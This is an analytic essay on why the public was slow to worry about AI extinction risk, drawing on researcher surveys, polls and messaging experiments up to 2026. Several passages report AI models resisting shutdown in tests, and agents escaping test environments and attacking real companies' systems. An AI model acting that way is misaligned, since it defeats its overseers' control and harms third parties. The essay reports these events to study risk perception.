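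People in the AI industry also disagree about the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four writers who called extinction a Hollywood plotline, was a vice president at Google. LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, compared fears of AI to past panics about radio and bicycles. A company that sells AI can gain from reassuring the public as well as from alarming it, so anyone who discounts warnings because of who gives them should discount these reassurances too.

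### Warnings from people with less to gain

The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are advertising is that people with no product to sell give the same warning. Turing and Wiener gave it decades before any AI company existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, publicly criticised the industry's approach to safety or the state of the world when they left.

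Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence is an existential threat. The nurse also thinks an employee at an AI company would be 30 percent likely to resign and warn the public if the danger were real, and 5 percent likely if it were not. Such a resignation should raise the nurse's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a warning from someone who gives up a job to give it can be stronger evidence than one from a chief executive.

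Giving up a job suggests that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. Former employees may still own shares or hope to work for a group that campaigns on AI safety. They may also have learned to fear superintelligence from the same colleagues, in which case their resignations are not independent judgements. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, because most of the industry's predictions have been wrong.

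A credible messenger also has to reach people. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares how many views the resignation posts received on the social network X.

| Who resigned | When | Approximate views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | 1 million within 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

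Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same as Coxon, so the argument and the speaker's credentials explain little of the difference in reach. The number of views is not the number of people who saw the post, and many who saw it may have scrolled past. But much of the public had probably not heard of any departing researcher before September 2026, so they never had to decide whether to trust one.

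### The complaint that journalists spread the fear

Other critics think the public heard about extinction too often. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on how the press turned against large technology companies, made this complaint most fully in Freethink. In Weiss-Blatt's view, journalists in 2023 presented a choice between utopia and apocalypse and focused mostly on the apocalypse. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover that June.

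Editors had a commercial reason to run alarming stories about AI. A *Guardian* writer said an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read item on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

This is compatible with the low counts, because even if only 3 articles in 100 mention extinction, many people will see it if those articles are among the most prominent and most read. Some of the public's calm in 2023 therefore cannot be explained by people not having seen the story. A handful of dramatic articles over a few months may also have been enough for people to recognise the danger in a poll, but not to think of it a year later.

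Weiss-Blatt also criticizes journalists for quoting these warnings without examining the movements behind them. These are effective altruism, which tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and the rationality movement, which grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings. Freethink names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since been convicted of a felony, as the largest funders. It adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas influenced them and who pays for their work.

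The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of this community, made a similar complaint in *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) after coverage surged in 2026. Torres argues that many journalists who interview people warning about superintelligence know little about those people's wider beliefs or their movement's part in starting the race to build it.

Knowing who funds the organisations that issue warnings helps a reader judge how independent those warnings are. If ten organisations depend on the same three donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten organisations with separate funding. Shared funding does not show that a warning is false. The same reasoning applies to groups that the industry pays to oppose regulation.

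The funding complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge of advertising. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the site heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If Habryka is right, some of these leaders feared superintelligence before they had anything to sell, which makes their warnings more likely to be sincere, though not necessarily correct.

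If journalists rarely named the funders, few people can have dismissed the warnings because of who paid for them. Distrust of the companies is a more plausible explanation for the public's calm, since most people already had an opinion about them. But the main reasons Americans gave in 2023 for rejecting the CAIS statement did not include a suspicion that someone was trying to sell them something.

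## Whether low public concern is a mistake

Most explanations of why people were slow to worry about superintelligence treat their calm as a mistake. People who blame a missing mental image, faith in an off switch or distrust of AI companies usually assume that a well-informed person would have worried.

People had at least four respectable reasons not to be concerned about superintelligence. Experts disagreed, so the public had no clear signal to follow. Earlier predictions of technological doom had failed. One person can do little about the danger. And for a long time, the evidence for it was theoretical.

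### What AI researchers thought

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each participant received one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Researchers | Median | Mean |
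|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. All three versions also cover disempowerment, so none of the figures is an estimate of extinction alone.

The second question covers only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, yet researchers gave it higher estimates than the first. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance and looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in its poll.

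The results of a larger survey seem to differ. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses that researchers at University College London collected in June and July 2024. An open question asked participants what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent of answers concerned existential risk, and 4 percent concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

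The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fake videos, just as the nurse gives extinction one chance in ten but worries about rents. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The open-ended question is weak evidence for this, because it let them name only one worry, and 51 percent of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable.

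Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took existential risk for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the estimates are too high. Self-selection can have large effects. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a version of the first question to people who had come to hear Soares speak at Harvard. Their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent.

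AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, gives response rates of 15 percent for that survey and 4 percent for the London survey in its *FAQ*. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the London survey. Their figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited, while the 4 percent figure counts only the 4,260 responses in the final analysis. Whichever figure is used, most people invited to either survey did not answer.

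The public looks slow to worry compared with the people who signed the CAIS statement, but neither survey shows that it was less worried than the typical AI researcher. In the earlier American survey that Rethink Priorities describes, the public's median estimate put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 percent, three times the researchers' median. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 28 percent of the British public had said so in a 2023 government survey.

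AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023. That year, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 percent chose a slower one while 38 percent chose a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

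### Experts disagreed

Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. In Field's survey of experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

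A member of the public who heard Yampolskiy and LeCun on the radio could not have checked either man's reasoning, so it was sensible to hold no firm opinion. But that is different from thinking that AI is safe. If four engineers put the chance that a bridge will collapse today at 1 percent and a fifth puts it at 20 percent, their average is 4.8 percent, and few people would drive across.

Disagreement among experts counts against extreme views. If the evidence for catastrophe were overwhelming and easy to follow, most experts would presumably have accepted it. Grace and colleagues similarly take the spread of answers to show that experts share no strong evidence that catastrophe is either certain or implausible. That is as much a problem for someone who puts the risk above 90 percent as for someone who puts it at zero.

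### What a 5 percent chance would mean

The usual way to compare risks of different sizes is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do. If AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400 million deaths.

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or about 120 million in a century at the current rate. A 5 percent chance of extinction from AI would mean about 400 million expected deaths, more than three times as many, even without counting future generations. If half of that 5 percent were disempowerment without mass death, the expected deaths would still be about 200 million.

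| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million |
| 1.5% | 120 million, about the same as a century of road accidents |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 0.000005% | 400 |

Even a third of the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent would make the danger comparable to that of road accidents, which governments take seriously. Thinking that 5 percent is somewhat too high is therefore not enough reason to reject the conclusion.

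The weak point in the expected-loss calculation is the probability. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. There are no past human extinctions to count, as an insurer counts house fires. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The bottom row of the table shows the expected loss when 5 percent is divided by a million. But an unreliable estimate is a reason to use a range of probabilities rather than zero, which is no better supported than 5 percent.

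Whether to act on a large expected loss also depends on how much action would reduce it. Suppose a $100 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. It would prevent eight million expected deaths at a cost of $12,500 each, while American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the programme had no effect on the risk, it would waste the money however large the danger. Someone can therefore accept the 5 percent estimate and still put AI behind other problems because they doubt that anything would help.

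Researchers seem to have made a similar distinction. In 2023, 54 percent called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in their field, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at that time than other AI problems.

### Predictions of doom had failed before

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. In 2008 some people feared that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Someone who remembers predictions like these has reason to discount the next one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the field of AI also has a reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises.

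How much to discount a new prediction of doom depends on how many earlier ones have failed. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has never happened in *n* similar trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. After 50 failed predictions of doom, the chance that the next one is right would be 1 in 52, or about 2 percent, which would still be a serious risk by the arithmetic above.

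Laplace's rule treats all the predictions as alike, but some had almost no scientific support, and others came only partly true because people acted to prevent the harm, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be alive to record it. People would therefore find no extinctions in the record whether such dangers were rare or common, although a long run of smaller predicted disasters that failed to happen would be more informative.

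### One person can do little

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because a single vote almost never changes the result. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. A nurse who reads about it for an hour will probably change nothing, but might improve someone's week by working on the hospital's rota instead.

This is a good defence of how people spend their attention if they care mainly about effects on themselves, but a weaker one if they care about everyone. Suppose a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would save eight million lives in expectation, so the vote would save 0.8. The numbers are invented, but they show how a tiny chance of making a difference can matter when the stakes are large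 enough.

People's powerlessness is also not evidence about the size of the danger. A passenger who cannot fly the plane may sensibly read a magazine during turbulence, but their calm does not show that the plane is safe. The argument therefore explains why someone might rank extinction low among their concerns or avoid thinking about it, but it gives them no reason to tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely.

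### The evidence was theoretical

Until recently, the case for extinction risk rested on reasoning about machines that did not exist. Game-playing agents that pursued the wrong reward illustrated this reasoning, but an agent that goes in circles in a game is far less capable than a system that could outwit humanity. People are right to be wary of long arguments about unfamiliar things.

Researchers shared some of that caution. Grace and colleagues asked them about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median researcher gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance, and that trait is central to the argument that people could lose control of AI.

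How much evidence people should demand before acting depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A person who smells gas opens a window before finding the leak. If a theory predicts that the first full demonstration will be fatal, people can't wait for that demonstration before they act. But partial evidence is possible, and someone who dismissed the theory in 2022 could fairly have asked for it.

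By late 2026 there was some empirical evidence, including models that resisted shutdown in tests and AI agents that got out of their test environments, but it has not ended the disagreement. Some insiders' estimates of the risk are very high. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Klainerman, a mathematician, replies that striking recent results do not by themselves show that AI's general intelligence has begun to accelerate on its own. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for the 2026 study of intelligence explosions were also divided over whether one was possible. The objection that all the evidence is theoretical was stronger in 2022 than it is now, so low public concern could have been reasonable then and become careless since.

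### A position between alarm and dismissal

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort views by whether a person takes seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will sweep society aside and the wish to keep institutions as they are.

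Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In their example from medicine, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, while others reply that drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether people could make them faster.

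They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they test for it, though in their first results expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever developers do, so they want a broad set of defences that includes more than making AI systems pursue the right goals. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences.

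On this view, someone who worries little about sudden extinction but a good deal about weak institutions has not made an obvious mistake. The main question is whether bottlenecks would slow harm as well as benefits. Clinical trials delay new medicines because drug makers obey the law, but a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would not, and neither would an AI system that had escaped control. Such a system would still need materials, machines and time, which would give a resilient society chances to stop it.

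### When "bias" is a circular explanation

Many writers go from the public's calm to a flaw in human psychology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier paper by Jason Matheny, which suggested that people "may be poorly equipped to recognize or plan for extinction risks". That may be true. It becomes circular when someone uses it to dismiss disagreement about AI, as follows:

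1. Superintelligence is very dangerous.
2. Most people are not very worried about it.
3. So most people are making a mistake.
4. A bias explains the mistake.
5. So their lack of worry is no reason to doubt that superintelligence is very dangerous.

The fifth step defends the first, but the third step already relies on the first. A sceptic therefore has no reason to accept the argument unless someone has shown independently that the danger is great.

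A sceptic can reason the same way from the opposite premise, that the danger is small, and blame other people's fear on films or a taste for apocalypse. Many researchers lean that way. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of new technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed.

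Psychological explanations of low public concern can be correct even if the public is not mistaken. For example, a lack of familiar examples may explain why few people named AI when asked about extinction, whether or not AI is dangerous.

### Finding a bias without knowing the risk

Researchers can sometimes show that people have misjudged a risk without knowing its size themselves. For example, when a change in the question shifts estimates by a factor of nearly a million, at least some of the estimates must be badly wrong. But such a contradiction does not show whether people worry too little or too much.

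A better test of the intangibility explanation would vary how easy a danger is to picture and keep everything else the same. Researchers could describe a burning city and a chain of software failures, giving both the same probability, death toll and date. If people consistently gave less weight to the software failures, then how easily they could picture a threat would be distorting their judgement. But they might be overreacting to the burning city rather than underreacting to the software failures.

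Low concern about AI can also be judged against how people treat other risks. The nurse may pay to insure a house against a one in a thousand chance of fire, yet do nothing about what they consider a one in ten chance of everyone dying. These choices may be consistent, because insurance reliably pays out and the nurse may know of nothing that would reliably reduce the risk from AI. A fair test would offer equally effective ways to reduce each risk at the same price.

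Past forecasts can show whether forecasters tend to expect AI progress too early or too late. In 2023, researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years. By October 2026, Klainerman had cited a *Le Monde* headline in which a mathematician said that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

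These errors matter most for people who were calm because they thought powerful AI was far away. We can say they underestimated how fast it was coming without knowing the probability of extinction. But the same forecasts cannot show that people were wrong to expect humans to keep control of powerful AI once it arrived.

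## What raises concern: arguments, messages and incidents

Anyone who knows what changes people's minds about superintelligence can try to work backwards to what had kept them calm. The main explanations make different predictions:

- If people lacked information, a clear argument should raise their concern, especially among those who had never heard it.
- If the threat was hard to picture, a vivid story or a real case should do more than an argument.
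- If people distrusted the messengers, they should take a warning more seriously from an independent insider than from a chief executive.

Finding that something raises concern may not show why people were unconcerned before, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. A vivid film might alarm someone who had been calm for an unrelated reason, such as having more urgent worries. Messages also rarely let researchers test one explanation at a time. A television interview with a famous scientist, for example, combines an argument, a memorable face and a trusted source.

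### Articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults, to see whether news articles and videos about AI could change their views. Participants answered questions about human extinction, read or watched one item, and answered the questions again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Between 26 and 64 percent of participants, depending on the item, added AI to their list of three likely causes of extinction or moved it higher on it.

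The change in the lists is weak evidence that beliefs changed. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when a researcher asks about extinction again, and may have forgotten it a week later. The observatory also counted a move down the list as no effect, so careless answers could only raise the measured effect. The average estimates do not have that flaw, but the observatory gave every participant something to read or watch, so there was no control group. Without one, nobody can tell how far the answers would have drifted anyway, or how many people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

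Videos raised estimates more than articles did, possibly because they are more vivid. One reader of the results noticed that a CNN clip with the physicist Stephen Hawking did especially well, so his reputation may have mattered as much as the format.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items, and added a question about concern. The table gives the approximate average changes.

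| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction from AI (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

Concern rose after every item. The observatory suggests that people responded more to outlets they trusted. More than 80 percent of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News, and concern rose least after the two Fox items. The estimates of extinction risk fit this explanation less well, because *Time* published both the article with the largest effect and one of the two with the smallest. With only 50 people per item, chance could also explain many of the differences.

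Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a control group, and in two of the three, headlines about catastrophe slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm. So warnings have some effect on people who read them, but the effect of headlines alone is small.

It is less clear which kind of warning works best. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to each read one of four texts that took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned. A story about humanity gradually losing control had the largest average effect, and an abstract explanation of how machines pursue goals had the smallest. The intangibility explanation predicts this order, but each text had only 25 readers, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also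 asked participants how the text had affected them instead of measuring their concern before and after, so some may have overstated the effect out of politeness.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more demanding test took place at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case for extinction risk. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares were able to match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them.

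Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so these averages are approximate. Most did not change their answer, but 29 chose a higher range after the event and six a lower one.

The size of the change depended on how much people already knew. The table leaves out one participant who had heard nothing about the subject.

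| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This seems to support the idea that people were calm because they lacked information. Newcomers learned the most and changed their views the most, while people who knew the argument well had little left to learn. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a trend.

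But the newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's. If ignorance had been keeping them calm, they should have started lower. These newcomers were unusual, however, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the matched participants already agreed with the CAIS statement. The result shows that a sympathetic newcomer can become more worried within an hour, but it doesn't show that the typical American would.

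The study also had no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to the speaker. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because they were not persuaded. The question required participants to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates in both surveys. Field's survey of AI experts found almost no change after they read a short passage, which fits the small changes among the best-informed people at Harvard.

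### Making a distant risk feel close

An argument can change what people believe and still leave the danger hard to picture. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make distant risks vivid by having people write about them as events in their own lives. Their program asks each participant about their circumstances, then uses a language model to start a story in which the event happens to them. The participant continues the story and can accept or ignore phrases the program suggests.

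Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk. In one, with 1,007 adults, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 adults, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned the rest either to read a ready-made story on the same topic or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

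The table shows how much more the personal stories affected people than the alternatives did, in standard deviations.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk felt closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
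| Support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person who wrote a personal story would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time. The effect on feelings was almost the same for both topics. The effect on support for action was much less consistent, and the effect on support for science funding was small.

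People can therefore come to feel close to something they have never experienced, which is encouraging if the only obstacle is that superintelligence is hard to picture. But making it feel close may not change what people want governments to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected opinions on science funding to be harder to change because Americans have more settled political views about it. They also found that people who knew little about an issue tended to change their views most, as at Harvard.

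This method would be harder to use for human extinction, because a first-person story about it ends when the writer dies, while a story about a morning commute without satellite navigation can continue into the rest of the day. Participants could still write about the weeks before extinction, when banks, hospitals or their own employer could no longer correct the systems they relied on.

### Which messages would people act on?

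Trippenbach and colleagues focused on what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, more than on what people believe. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act.

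Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

The method measures which messages people prefer, not how many people each message would persuade. The nurse might be willing to sign a petition on any of the six themes, but would still have to mark one message in each round as the least persuasive. A theme can therefore come last even if it would persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence can distort its result. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Better-written messages about extinction might have placed higher.

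Respondents were also only predicting their own behaviour and did not have to sign anything. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own employment to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The jobs theme, which had the most persuasive messages, might therefore produce less political action than the survey suggests.

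These results are compatible with the experiments in which articles and talks about extinction raised concern, because a message can convince someone that a danger is real without giving them anything to do about it. People can also support action against a danger they do not believe in. In July 2026, the consultancy Engagious held focus groups in which participants supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

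Evidence about what people actually do is scarce. SmarterArticles argues that the warnings of September 2026 changed beliefs but not behaviour, and cites a march of about 300 people past the London offices of AI companies on 28 February 2026. PauseAI described the march as the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety. But the march took place six months before the warnings, so it cannot show how people responded to them.

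### Terror management theory

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because they remind people that they will die. They base this on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. When something reminds them of death, they hold those beliefs more strongly.

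Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone reminds people of their own death.
2. Reminders of death make people defend the view of the world they already have.
3. For most people, that view does not include a catastrophe caused by AI.
4. So they dismiss the warning.

The last step does not follow for everyone. A woman who sees herself above all as a mother might defend that worldview by demanding stricter AI laws. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI risk. They also note that people who already work on AI safety seem able to think about extinction without turning away.

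For many years, the research behind the theory looked strong. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a moderate average effect. Then a large replication project, Many Labs 4, repeated one of the best-known studies. In the 1994 original, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read an essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country.

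Many Labs 4 found no such effect among 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Its 2022 report concluded that the original finding was a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist. Defenders of the theory had argued from an earlier version of the data that the effect appeared in laboratories that recruited enough people and followed expert advice. Other researchers then reanalysed the data, using many different rules for including laboratories, and found little support for the effect.

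This result weakens the second premise, but people may still change the subject simply because they dislike thinking about death. Many people put off writing a will for that reason. Many Labs 4 tested whether thoughts of death make people more loyal to their country, not whether people avoid unpleasant messages.

Experiments on AI messages give further reasons to doubt that thoughts of death make people reject warnings. If they did, articles about extinction should have lowered concern or left it unchanged, but the observatory found that every item it tested raised concern. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* predicted that everyone on Earth would die, and it raised estimates of the likelihood of extinction more than any other item. In Seismic's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though those weapons also bring death to mind. Focus group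 participants who discussed the dangers to children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves.

A supporter of the theory could reply that people pay attention to a shocking message at first and dismiss it later. The observatory did not question its participants again after a week or a month, so its results cannot rule that out.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, Engagious ran dial tests that incidentally compared two ways of making a catastrophe seem plausible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in which participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each part of a message.

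The first-round script, used on 28 and 29 July, presented warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. All three run companies that develop AI. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the full extent of an incident involving an OpenAI model had become public. The model had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and reports that participants became much more willing to believe in future catastrophes. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

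Both the intangibility and distrust explanations predict this. The new script described a real event instead of an abstract possibility, and it no longer relied on conservatives trusting the heads of technology companies. The comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

Other changes to the script may have helped. The claim that AI makes people dumber had not worked because users did not think it was true of themselves, so Engagious said instead that AI was dehumanising. It also admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*, apparently as comparisons rather than as reasons to laugh. Engagious gives no figures for these effects, and a few focus groups cannot represent the country.

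A better experiment would give everyone the same warning but randomly vary whether it came from a chief executive, an employee who had just resigned, or a scientist with no connection to the industry. None of the experiments on AI messages described here did this.

### The warnings and incidents of 2026

In 2026, events outside researchers' control created a natural experiment. The public heard about real incidents, warnings from insiders and rapid progress in AI while pollsters kept asking about extinction. The table lists the main events beside the polls.

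| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll result |
|---|---|---|
| March to 2 April | | YouGov: 45% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 29 May to 3 June | | The Argument: 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely |
| July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies call for ways to slow development | |
| July and August | Reports of AI agents escaping from tests | |
| By 19 August | | Existential Risk Observatory: 34% name AI without a prompt |
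| 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress | |
| 13 to 15 September | | Politico: 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac University Poll: 73% concerned about human survival |

The summer's incidents involved AI agents that companies were testing internally. Some agents took unauthorised actions outside the tests, including attacks on real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated.

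*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates Coxon's resignation to Monday 7 September, although SmarterArticles puts it a day later. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Besides Hubinger, they included Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models. Marks wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

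Some of these insiders were more independent of the industry than others. Coxon had given up his job at Anthropic, though the journalist Karl Bode pointed out that Coxon had been there for only four months. Marks and Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, and Amodei ran it. By the end of the week, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

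### What the dates can rule out

Coxon's resignation cannot explain why 34 percent of the observatory's participants named AI unprompted, because the observatory had published that figure about three weeks earlier.

The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents caused the rise in unprompted awareness. The incidents' role is uncertain. As late as mid-August, most participants in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of one of the most serious incidents, though the observatory's participants may follow technology more closely. The observatory's previous survey was in December 2025, so awareness could have risen in the spring, before any of the incidents became public.

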